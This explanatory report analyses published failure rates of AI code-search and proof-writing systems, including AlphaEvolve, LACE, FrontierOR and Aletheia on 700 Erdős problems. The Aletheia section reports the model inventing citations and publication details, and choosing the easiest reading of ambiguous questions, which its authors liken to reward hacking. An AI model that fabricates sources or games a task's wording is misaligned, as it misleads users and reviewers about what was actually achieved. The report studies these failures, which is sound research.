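The team gave promising constructions to Deep Think, another Google system, to prove that they worked for all such primes. Deep Think tried to derive a formula for the size and prove it. The team compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes, and in one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a complete Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the team checked the argument by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

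### Why the 67 problems have no simple score

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Their abstract and conclusions give no exact numbers. A tally would be hard to produce, as some of the individual results show.

| Task | Best result by others | AlphaEvolve's result | Problem for a tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | A record in one dimension of a problem that covers many |
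| Small sets whose differences include every number from 1 to n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Success came only after the team supplied code for a known construction |
| The upper bound from Fourier analysis (lower is better) | 0.32831, or 0.3102 unpublished | 0.3216 | Better than one of the two bounds but not the other |
| Lower bound for the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, the exact value | 1.5080 | A clear miss |
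| Counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs | None known | None found | The conjecture may be true |

The study includes several searches for counterexamples to true conjectures. No such counterexamples exist, so counting these searches as failures would understate the system's performance.

Some matches also involved almost no search, so they mainly test the model's memory. For three classical inequalities with known answers, the model proposed the right type of function almost immediately, often a Gaussian (the bell curve). Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the problem from its scoring function. When the team hid the purpose of a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, the model still recognised a useful function from number theory, but its best bound was 0.938, compared with about 0.993 in the literature.

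A result can also change category with more running time. On one problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, a quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.901564 with a different method. The team later ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and reached 0.961. A tally made just before this second run would have counted AlphaEvolve as behind on this problem.

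### Failed attempts and the influence of the user

Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most reliable where small improvements in a candidate produce small improvements in its score. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, doesn't distinguish cylinders that almost touch from cylinders that are far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. An unsuitable score can therefore make a search fail even if the model's programs are reasonable.

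Hints also had a large effect. One problem concerned Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through that point. The best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only around q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then repeated the experiment with the same language model and evaluator, but added a sentence to the prompt saying that q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later it matched the known result.

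In another case, the team's target was wrong. They believed they knew the exact range of values for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by ruling out all other values. It repeatedly failed to rule out some values just outside the expected range. When the team looked at its best polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions and that the range was probably larger. On this basis they conjectured two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. Before the team noticed the mistake, a simple comparison with the target would have counted the search as a failure.

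Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took, on average, a few hours at most. They also say that their prompting improved with practice and that experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users. Bäuerle and colleagues studied experts who spent many months working out which hidden constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The success counts therefore describe how AlphaEvolve performs with skilled users, some of whom had helped develop it.

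### Cheap models, expensive models and the number of calls

Georgiev and colleagues came closest to measuring the quality of individual candidates when they compared two language models on one of the overlap problems. They ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if its calls were of similar length, its search cost between one-fifteenth and two-fifteenths as much. Running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, and cost a few dollars in total.

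The expensive model produced better suggestions on average, but this comparison does not measure how often either model was wrong. A model may need twice as many calls because it writes more broken code, or because its working programs make smaller improvements. The ratio tended to be larger on harder problems, and on Nikodym sets the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

A lower error rate does not guarantee a better search. Experiments that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than those that occasionally used a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap model's ideas are worse on average but add variety. This fits the white paper's choice to combine a fast model with a strong one, although in its test on matrix multiplication, the small model alone did worse than the mixture.

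The list of 67 problems counts the same overlap problem as a single improvement, although the team ran 170 experiments on it to study the effect of running more searches in parallel: 100 with two parallel threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty. Using more threads produced good constructions sooner but took more calls in total.

### The missing share of failed candidates

Neither paper reports what share of AlphaEvolve's candidates crashed, broke a constraint or failed an early test. Novikov and colleagues describe their accompanying online notebook as a collection of the new mathematical results. Georgiev and colleagues say their repository contains code for some of the experiments, further details of the problems and examples of evolved programs. Neither description mentions a log of every candidate, which a reader would need to calculate a failure rate.

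Google has since released AlphaEvolve commercially, with a private preview on Google Cloud announced in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and general availability in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* gives no failure rate, but recommends the system for searches in which "all candidates are functionally correct" and only some perform well enough. This describes the kind of problem that suits AlphaEvolve, not a measured error rate of zero. The white paper's cascade includes a small-scale test because some candidates are faulty.

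The error rate per candidate cannot be worked out from the per-problem figures. As a rough illustration, a search that generates 3,000 independent candidates per problem could succeed on about 19 problems out of 20 even if 999 out of 1,000 candidates fell short of the best known result. If half the candidates succeeded, the search would also succeed on nearly every problem. The per-problem figures also don't show how many of the failed candidates were wrong and how many were correct but mediocre.

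The per-problem figures may still be the most useful for someone deciding whether to try AlphaEvolve. They suggest that an expert with a well-posed construction problem, a fast evaluator and a similar budget has a good chance of matching the best known result and a smaller chance of beating it. They don't measure how likely an untested program picked at random from the search is to run.

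## Program-search systems that published their failure rates

Unlike the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve teams, several groups reported in papers from 2025 and 2026 what share of their candidates failed. The rates range from 0% to more than 90%. The groups used different models, but they also differed in how much code the model had to write, what they counted as a failure, and how many repairs they allowed before counting.

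### Programs that do not run

In *irace-evo*, Chacón Sartori and Blum (2025) used Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, to rewrite one function of a C++ program, and 21 of the 315 variants it wrote over ten runs (6.7%) failed to compile. The program packs items into bins of different sizes and costs, and the function rates the possible places for the next item. The model wrote five variants per round, each starting from the original function rather than from an earlier variant.

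The first two runs had 4 and 6 failures among 30 variants (13% and 20%), while three other runs had none. Thirty variants are too few to establish a rate. One standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of variants and z = 1.96. For 4 failures in 30, this gives 0.175 ± 0.122, or about 5% to 30%. All 315 variants together give about 4% to 10%, if the ten runs shared the same underlying rate.

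The largest count covers about 102,000 programs. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) describes LACE, a system that evolves programs for assigning the rows of a table to categories. Each candidate is a complete Python class that prepares the data, trains one or more standard statistical models and predicts the category of new rows. Three language models each generated programs for 68 tasks, with five runs per task and 100 candidates per run.

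LACE tests each candidate on ten splits of the data and treats it as valid only if all ten give a usable score. By this definition, 30.4% of the recorded candidates were invalid. Failures include syntax errors, missing classes, predictions of the wrong shape and exceeding the time limit, which was one hour for most tasks and four hours for the largest. In one example, a program tried to get probabilities from a type of classifier that doesn't provide them.

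The models wrote the first program of each run before receiving any feedback. That program was invalid in 212 of 340 runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next, 114 of 340 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 69 of 340 with GPT-5.4-mini. All 395 of these runs still ended with a valid program. But LACE returns the best program it has found, so a run could end with an invalid one only if all 100 candidates failed.

The share of invalid programs did not fall steadily during the search. In the median run, it was 25% among the initial programs, 33% in the next generation and 25% in every later one. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the median fell from 75% to 50%, then rose to 58% in the last generation. One reason is that changing a program often breaks it. Of the offspring of valid programs, 28% were invalid.

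A model that only chooses from a list has fewer ways to fail. *REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to speed up the code that runs neural networks. At each step the model proposes changes from a fixed set, such as splitting a loop into smaller blocks, and no change in the set alters what the program computes. The model can still misspell the name of a change or propose one that doesn't fit the current code. If every proposal in a step has one of these errors, the system chooses without the model, which Tang and colleagues call a fallback.

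OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o1-mini never caused a fallback. The fallback rate was 0.08% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 0.17% for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion. It rose to 10.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 17.2% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. A step with one valid proposal and several invalid ones doesn't count as a fallback, so the share of invalid proposals may be much higher than these figures.

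### Programs that run but give wrong answers

Programs that run without crashing often fail to produce output that meets the constraints. The clearest evidence comes from *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 problems taken from research papers on routing, scheduling and similar planning tasks. Twelve language models each wrote a complete solver for every problem from a plain-language description. After up to five rounds of debugging, 81% to 99% of the programs ran without crashing on a tiny test case, depending on the model. On large cases, the programs found a solution that met every constraint only 9% to 69% of the time.

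In some of the remaining large cases, the program ran out of time rather than giving a wrong answer. In others, the program never reached the large case because it had failed a screening test on the tiny one. That test rejected programs that were too slow, broke a constraint or gave an answer more than 10% worse than the reference.

*FrontierOR* also classifies the errors. The two most common types are wrong or missing constraints, such as a forgotten capacity limit, and interface errors, such as output fields with the wrong names. Coding bugs such as undefined variables come next. The mix depends on the model:

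- Constraint errors made up 35% to 46% of the errors of Grok-4.20, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They were also the largest group for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at 39%.
- Coding bugs were the largest group for Gemini 3.1 Pro (35%) and Claude Fable 5 (32%).

These percentages are shares of each model's own errors. Claude Fable 5 had the best results of the twelve models, so its larger share of coding bugs doesn't mean it wrote more of them than weaker models did.

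A program that ignores a capacity limit can run without crashing, so a count of crashes would miss the error. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) included errors of this kind in their count in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*. They translated two functions of Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter, to run on graphics processors (GPUs). They built their search on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They compared the new code's output with the original's, tested physical requirements such as conservation laws, and checked for memory errors.

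With the ordinary search, 55% of the candidates compiled and passed the checks. The share rose to 90% when the search also used what Jha and colleagues call certificates. A certificate records which choices caused an earlier failure, which requirement they violated and the evidence for this. The search then rejects or repairs any later candidate that repeats that combination of choices. The 90% therefore reflects these rejections and repairs as well as the model's own output.

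The comparison also covers only the settings the code runs with, not the writing of whole functions, and it used Qwen3-Coder-Plus, while GPT-5.6-Sol produced the main results. Jha and colleagues don't state the number of proposals, but every share they report is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 proposals per version. If there were 20, the 95% intervals would be about 34% to 74% without certificates and 70% to 97% with them.

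Whole routines can be much harder. *CelloAI Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on porting three GPU routines from another particle-physics simulation. An attempt succeeded only if the new code fitted into the existing program, compiled and passed a validation step. On the hardest routine, most models never succeeded, and the best result was 2 successes in 10 attempts.

A stricter check can raise the failure rate without any change to the candidates. *More with Less* (2026) compares two systems that translate scientific code. The first check compiled each translation, ran it and examined the output. The second, stricter check used a language model to review the results. It lowered the pass rates by 8.3% to 17.3% for one system and by 6.5% to 19.1% for the other, depending on the model that wrote the code. No translation that failed the first check passed the second. The language-model checker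 can also make mistakes, so the lower pass rates may be wrong too.

LACE's figures also undercount failures, because the software doesn't enforce some of the rules in its prompt, such as a limit of three models per program. Kitharidis and colleagues examined the 1,020 final programs and confirmed that 22 had counted as valid despite breaking such rules, 13 of them by combining four models.

### Working programs that do not improve on their parents

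Most of LACE's valid programs scored lower than the programs they came from. Kitharidis and colleagues compared 66,700 pairs in which both parent and offspring were valid. The offspring scored lower in 72.6% of the pairs, higher in 22.1% and the same in 5.3%. When invalid offspring are included, only about 15% of all offspring beat a valid parent.

This share is low partly because each offspring has to beat its parent, which LACE draws from the four best programs it has found so far. The gains were also small, with a median of 0.23 percentage points of accuracy per improving step, but they added up over a run. The median run made its last improvement in the seventh of eight generations. On data that the search had not used, the final program beat the first working one by a median of about 3 percentage points.

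The share of improving offspring hardly varied between models, although the share of valid programs varied a great deal.

| Model in LACE | Valid share of all candidates | Share of valid pairs in which the offspring beat its parent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87.3% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 46.8% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini's main advantage by this measure was that more of its programs worked. The pairs give an imperfect comparison, because finding better parents leaves a model with a harder target.

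The certificates of Jha and colleagues also improved correctness more than they improved the best results. With certificates, the share of proposals that passed the checks and raised speed by more than 10% grew from 50% to 80%, but the share with gains above 20% grew only from 30% to 35%. The best gain on inputs not used in the search was 66.5% without certificates and 68.6% with them. Someone who needs only one fast program would have lost little by searching without certificates, which produced more errors but cost less in total.

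Whether a candidate counts as an improvement can depend on which problems it is tested on. One of the ten functions that Chacón Sartori and Blum obtained beat the original in 97% of comparisons on the largest problems of one type, but in none on the largest problems of another. The two types differed only in how a bin's cost rises with its size.

*FrontierOR* found a similar gap when three search systems improved solvers for 50 hard problems. Each system could test 20 candidates per problem on one large case. A program succeeded if its answer was at most 1% worse than that of Gurobi, a commercial solver, and it took no longer than Gurobi. The final programs from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, succeeded on 96% of the cases used in the search but on only 76% of the other cases. On 9 of the 50 problems, the new program did worse than the old one on the other cases, even though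 it had scored at least as well on the case the evaluator used.

Repetition is harder to measure. Kitharidis and colleagues described each valid program by its preparation steps, its model types, the way it combined them and the names of its adjustable settings. The 70,998 valid programs gave 65,298 different descriptions, so about 8% repeated an earlier one. This figure can overcount repeats, because two programs with the same description can use different numerical settings. It can also undercount them, because renaming a setting makes an old idea look new and because programs with different structures can behave identically. Weindel and Heckel removed repeats of this last kind from their version of FunSearch.

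### What moves the failure rate

The measurements differ too much for a simple ranking of the systems.

| Source | What the model wrote or chose | Sample | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Changes from a fixed set, six models | Number of steps not given | Every proposal in a step is invalid | 0% to 17.2% |
| Chacón Sartori and Blum | One C++ function, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 315 variants | Does not compile | 6.7% |
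| Kitharidis and colleagues | A complete Python class, three models | About 34,000 candidates per model | No usable score on all ten splits | 12.7% to 53.2% |
| Jha and colleagues | Execution settings for GPU code, Qwen3-Coder-Plus | Not given | Does not compile or fails a correctness check | 45%, or 10% with certificates |
| *FrontierOR* | A complete solver, twelve models | 180 programs per model | Still crashes after up to five rounds of debugging | 1% to 19% |
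| *FrontierOR* | The same solvers | 900 large cases per model | No solution that meets every constraint | 31% to 91% |
| *CelloAI Benchmarks* | The hardest of three GPU routines, several models | 10 attempts for the best result | Does not fit in, compile or pass validation | 80% or more |

**Model strength.** Kitharidis and colleagues gave three models the same prompts and tasks, and the weakest produced about four times as many invalid programs as the strongest. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest models caused nearly all the fallbacks. A newer model isn't always more reliable. In *FrontierOR*, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, met every constraint on 47% of the large cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6-Sol, released that July.

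A model with a higher error rate can be the better choice for a search, because invalid candidates waste computing time but a search needs only a few very good ones. The small DeepSeek model with the 17.2% fallback rate made one neural-network layer 11.58 times as fast after 600 samples, while GPT-4o mini, which had no fallbacks, made it 11.33 times as fast. Kitharidis and colleagues chose Qwen3-Coder-Next because it found the best programs of the models they could run on their own machines, even though Qwen3.5-27B, another of those models, produced fewer invalid candidates.

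**Size of the editable part.** A fixed list leaves a model little room for error, a single function leaves more, and a complete program leaves the most. The table broadly fits this order, but it is weak evidence because the models and the definitions of failure also differ. None of these groups varied only the amount of editable code. A skeleton can also rule out invalid outputs altogether, as in FunSearch's cap set search.

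**Programming language.** A C++ compiler rejects undefined names and many mismatched types before the program starts, while Python usually reports them only when it reaches the faulty line. Compile failures in C++ and crashes in Python therefore cover different sets of mistakes. The 6.7% failure rate also excludes any C++ variants that compiled but crashed later.

**Prompts and sampling.** Chacón Sartori and Blum attribute compile errors mainly to vague prompts, small models and sampling settings. They saw much better code when they lowered one of these settings, top-p, from 1.0 to 0.9, which restricted the model to the most probable next words that together had 90% of the probability. They give no failure rates for either value.

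LACE gives the model the first error message from an invalid parent and the line of code that caused it. Even with this feedback, the offspring of invalid parents worked less often than first programs, which were written without any. With GPT-5.4-mini, 60.1% of these offspring worked, compared with 79.7% of first programs. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 23.9% and 37.6%.

This doesn't mean error messages are harmful. LACE keeps the four best programs as parents, so an invalid program can become a parent only when the search has found fewer than four valid ones. That happens mostly on tasks where working programs are rare. A fair test would give the model the same failed programs with and without the error messages.

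Jha and colleagues argue that error messages in a prompt don't stop a model from repeating a mistake, so their search enforces the certificates. Their experiment compares search with and without certificates. The improvement fits their argument, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the extra information in the prompt.

**Testing before submission.** A model that can run its own code can fix faults in a program before submitting it for scoring. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that allows this with OpenEvolve, which generates each candidate with a single model request. AgenticEvolve instead runs agents, language models that can use tools over many steps. An agent can edit a program, write test scripts and run them up to ten times before it submits the program. A failed submission uses part of the budget, so the agent has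 a reason to test first.

Each run of AgenticEvolve allowed 90 submissions, 30 for each of three agents, while OpenEvolve could test up to 180 candidates. The tasks were to design rules for packing bins and for scheduling jobs in a workshop. AgenticEvolve had better average results on both tasks with all three language models. It also did better than an otherwise identical version whose agents couldn't run tests, so testing seems to have helped.

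Failure rates from the two kinds of system aren't comparable, because one lets agents test their code privately and fix it before submitting. Agents could have run up to 900 tests for the 90 submissions, and a bug fixed after one of those tests wouldn't appear among the failed submissions. In OpenEvolve, the same bug would count as a failed candidate. Even if both models made the same number of mistakes, the system with private tests would have the lower published failure rate.

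Weindel and Heckel found that more reasoning per candidate was not worthwhile. Peng and colleagues cite the opposite finding for a system called Vesper, which got better results from a fixed amount of generated text when it produced fewer candidates and reasoned more about each. The better choice may depend on the resources needed to evaluate a candidate and on whether the model can test its ideas along the way.

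### How retries lower a published failure rate

Retries can make a model look far more reliable than it was on its first attempt. If each attempt fails independently with probability f and the software allows r retries, all the attempts fail with probability f^(r+1). With a failure rate of 50% per attempt, one retry lowers the published rate to 25%, and five lower it to 1.6%.

Real failures are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. LACE provides a test of the formula, since it writes four programs at the start of each run before the model receives any feedback. If a group published only whether at least one of the four worked, the failure rates would look like this:

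| Model | First program invalid | All four invalid | All four invalid, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 62.4% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.5% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Three extra attempts made all the models look much better, but they helped less than the formula predicts, especially for the two stronger models, whose failures were concentrated in particular runs.

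The 6.7% compile-failure rate from *irace-evo* may be affected in this way. The system retries a variant that fails to compile, up to a user-set limit, and Chacón Sartori and Blum don't say whether they counted failures before or after the retries. If they counted afterwards, and the attempts were independent, the failure rate per attempt would have been about 26% with one retry per variant and about 41% with two.

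*FrontierOR* states its repair rule but not the failure rate for first attempts. For the best models, 99% of programs ran after up to five rounds of debugging. If the first attempt and five repairs were independent, a failure rate as high as 46% per attempt would still give this result. The true first-attempt rate could be much lower, and the attempts are not independent, because the model builds each repair on the previous version.

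The fallback rates of Tang and colleagues similarly understate how often individual proposals were invalid, because a step falls back only when all its proposals fail. If each step contained two independent proposals, a fallback rate of 17.2% would mean that about 41% of proposals were invalid. With three proposals per step, the figure would be about 56%. The low discard count in *EliteTable* was also taken after repairs, so it measures how often the whole process failed rather than how often the model made a mistake. LACE avoids the problem by counting every invalid or timed-out candidate against its budget of 100.

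## Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems: error rates after a language-model check

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's proof-writing agent, on 700 Erdős problems. An evaluator cannot run a proof written in prose, so they used a language model to filter the responses. Mathematicians graded the 212 responses that passed and could give a definite grade to 200. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 (6.5% of the 200) answered the problem Erdős had intended. These error rates cover only responses that passed the filter, whereas most published rates for program search cover unfiltered candidates.

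### From 700 problems to 212 responses

The problems came from ErdosProblems.com, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he had always found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. On this site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had found published solutions to ten problems with this label.

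Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's design in a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier checks it, and a Reviser rewrites it. All three call a Gemini language model. The cycle ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset number of attempts. The Verifier is the language-model checker, and it works entirely in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean.

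The team separated checking from writing because the model could find mistakes in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it. The team isn't sure why. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

A language-model checker can miss false citations, which are a common kind of error. Without internet access, the model often cited papers that don't exist. After training with Google Search and a web browser, it did this much less but still misquoted real papers. In one answer about the divisors of whole numbers, it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. A checker would have to find and read the paper to notice the error.

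Aletheia worked through the 700 problems from 2 to 9 December. A team of mathematicians, most not experts in the relevant areas, then read the 212 responses quickly and narrowed them to 27 by about 21 December. Specialists on the team examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 definite grades |
|---|---|---|
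| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | – |
| Responses returned as potentially correct | 212 | – |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | – |
| Graded right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The 12 ambiguous responses hardly affect the result. Of all 212 responses, 65% would be flawed if the ambiguous ones were all right and 70% if they were all wrong.

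The quick first reading is a bigger source of uncertainty. It was apparently the only human check for 185 of the 212 responses, and the team accepted noisier judgments to get through them. A correct but badly explained proof could have ended up among the 137. Only 27 responses reached the specialists, so at least 36 of the 63 technically correct ones must have dropped out earlier, presumably because the first readers saw that they answered the wrong question.

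### Correct answers to misread problems

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not address the problem as intended. Feng and colleagues work through one case, problem 75, in detail.

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give any two joined points different colours. An independent set is a group of points with no edges between them. The problem, as stated on the website, was to find a graph that has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts contain large independent sets. For any ε > 0, every part with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

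Aletheia found a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson that supplies such a graph. With a suitable choice of function in the theorem, any part of the graph that needs k colours (for k of at least 3) has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. Turned round, a part with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. For n = 65,536, that is 7 colours. The points of the most common colour form an independent set, so this part has one with at least 65,536 / 7, or about 9,400, points. In general the independent set has at least

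n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3)

points, which exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n.

The argument is correct, and the website had copied the question accurately from a paper by Erdős. But after consulting outside experts, the team discovered that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others. He had left out the condition that the graph should also have ℵ₁ points, which Feng and colleagues spell out for a stronger form of the question. Without this condition, a solver can use a larger graph.

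Most of the misreadings came from terms with several valid meanings, such as "convolution". Bloom's website explained which meaning it used, but the team had not given Aletheia these explanations. Some of the 50 therefore reflect how the team set up the experiment. Better prompts would probably have reduced misreadings but might not have produced many more correct answers, because the intended problems are usually harder.

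In the companion paper, Feng and colleagues put more of the blame on the model. They report that it tends to interpret ambiguous questions in whatever way makes them easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody could have meant that. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well without doing the task.

That may be true, but the 50 answers are weak evidence for it, because easy misreadings would dominate the correct answers even if the model misread problems at random. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 700 problems, and half of these misreadings happen to make the problem trivial. It solves those 50, along with 13 of the 600 problems that it read properly. Four-fifths of its correct answers would then be to misread problems, although it misread only one problem in seven. (The 100 is invented. Nobody has counted the misreadings among the responses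 that failed.)

### Why the number of new solutions fell from nine to four

The 13 remaining answers are of very different kinds.

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found the first solution, as far as the team knows | 652, 1051 |
| Found the first solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Worked out a solution that turned out to exist already | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

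The answers in the last row are mostly citations with some explanation. Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman before he posed the question.

Problem 397, one of the rediscoveries, is about central binomial coefficients. The coefficient C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of such coefficients equal without using the same one twice. Aletheia found a formula that gives a different solution for every whole number from 3 upwards. For 3, it gives

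C(6,3) × C(8,4) × C(100,50) = C(4,2) × C(12,6) × C(98,49).

The first two factors on the left multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and the first two on the right to 6 × 924 = 5,544. Since C(100,50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98,49), the two sides are equal. So the answer to the question is no, and the proof is easy to check. The problem later turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

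At one point the team believed nine of its solutions were new. That number fell as they searched the literature, after they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Feng and colleagues attribute every reduction to the difficulty of determining what was already in the literature, not to mathematical mistakes.

The last reduction explains why two versions of the result circulate. The paper's first abstract gave five new solutions and eight from the literature, and Jiang and colleagues repeat those figures in their survey. Then Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the part of problem 935 that Aletheia solved was almost identical to a question in problem 367. He had posted the same construction on problem 367's web page on 20 November 2025. The team checked Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in the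 model's training data. On 5 February 2026 they reclassified the solution as a rediscovery, which left four new solutions and nine known ones.

It isn't always possible to tell whether Aletheia rediscovered a solution or copied it. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered problem 1089 in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's logs never show it opening their paper, but the paper's sequel appears in them many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit.

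At least five of the nine claims of novelty were therefore wrong, even though the mathematics was right. The other four may be wrong too. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and think it plausible that people had already found all of these results but not considered them worth publishing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an overview from 2026, still counts four results as novel.

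The team's experts judged that none of the four solutions would make a research paper on its own. The solution to problem 652, for example, follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues explain that AI solutions to Erdős problems often turn out to be already known because simple results like these are the most likely to have gone unnoticed in an old paper.

Some claims by other groups have held up better. AI systems solved Erdős Problem #728 a few weeks after the Aletheia run, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a search found no earlier solution. But Kevin Barreto, who worked on both projects, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones.

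### Disagreement among the graders

The solution to Problem 1051 is the most interesting of the four new ones, and the graders could not agree on whether Aletheia's first proof was correct. The problem concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that grow at least as fast as c^(2^n) for some c greater than 1. The question is whether the sum of all the fractions 1/(a_n · a_(n+1)) must be irrational.

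Five mathematicians graded the proof. Four accepted it, allowing for minor corrections as in the rest of the study. The fifth rejected it because an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" without giving details. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper prints a proof from a later run. Barreto has since formalised the solution in Lean, which confirms the theorem but doesn't settle whether the first text was an adequate proof. If only one person had graded the response, it could have been counted among either the 63 accepted or the 137 rejected.

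Even the 13 best solutions contained errors. According to the team's notes, at least six needed a correction or the removal of a wrong part:

- For 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that the team could not find, and used the wrong exponents from a similar one.
- The later proof for 1051 wrongly treated some inequalities as strict.
- For 654 and 1040, Aletheia answered one question correctly and another incorrectly.
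- For 591, it added a further result with an invalid argument.
- For 1105, it made up publication details for an unpublished paper.

A grader who failed every response containing a false statement would have passed at most seven of the 13. Feng and colleagues were more lenient, which is reasonable when looking for new mathematics, since most of these errors were easy to fix or remove. Their standard would be a poor one for someone who planned to use the text without corrections.

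### The 488 problems without a graded response

The study doesn't measure how often Aletheia was wrong before the check, because nobody graded its work on the other 488 problems. The Verifier may have rejected correct proofs for some of them, and others may have had no finished proof to grade. In a later test, the agent sometimes stated that it had found no solution and sometimes ran out of time, neither of which is a false claim.

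Aletheia's 63 technically correct responses cover 9% of the 700 problems, which is only a lower bound on how often it wrote a technically correct answer. If it had also written one for every ungraded and every ambiguous problem, the share would be 80%. That is implausible, but the published counts do not rule it out. Grading a small random sample could have narrowed the range. For example, if the team had graded Aletheia's last drafts for 50 of the 488 ungraded problems and found none correct, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of the 488 (some 29 problems) had a correct draft.

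The figure of 13 out of 700 (1.9%) also doesn't measure how often Aletheia proves open problems. Nine of the 13 solutions already existed, and two of the other four are partial. The 700 problems include some that people had already solved, some with faulty statements and some too open-ended to have a definite answer.

Each response may also be the last of several drafts, so the error rate per draft could be much higher than the rate per response, as with retries in program search.

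The team later gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system that Aletheia builds on, with the same underlying model and about twice as much computing per problem. Deep Think solved eight. Four of its five failures were problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution, so part of Aletheia's advantage may come from searching the literature rather than from better proofs. The comparison also favours Aletheia because it includes only problems on which Aletheia had succeeded, and so leaves out any that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not.

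### The cost of checking

Aletheia produced its responses in a week, but the team was still correcting the classification two months later. Mathematicians had to read 212 responses to find 13 that answered the intended problem. That is about 16 responses for each such answer, and 53 for each apparently new solution. Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had in mind, although they had expected verification to be the hard part.

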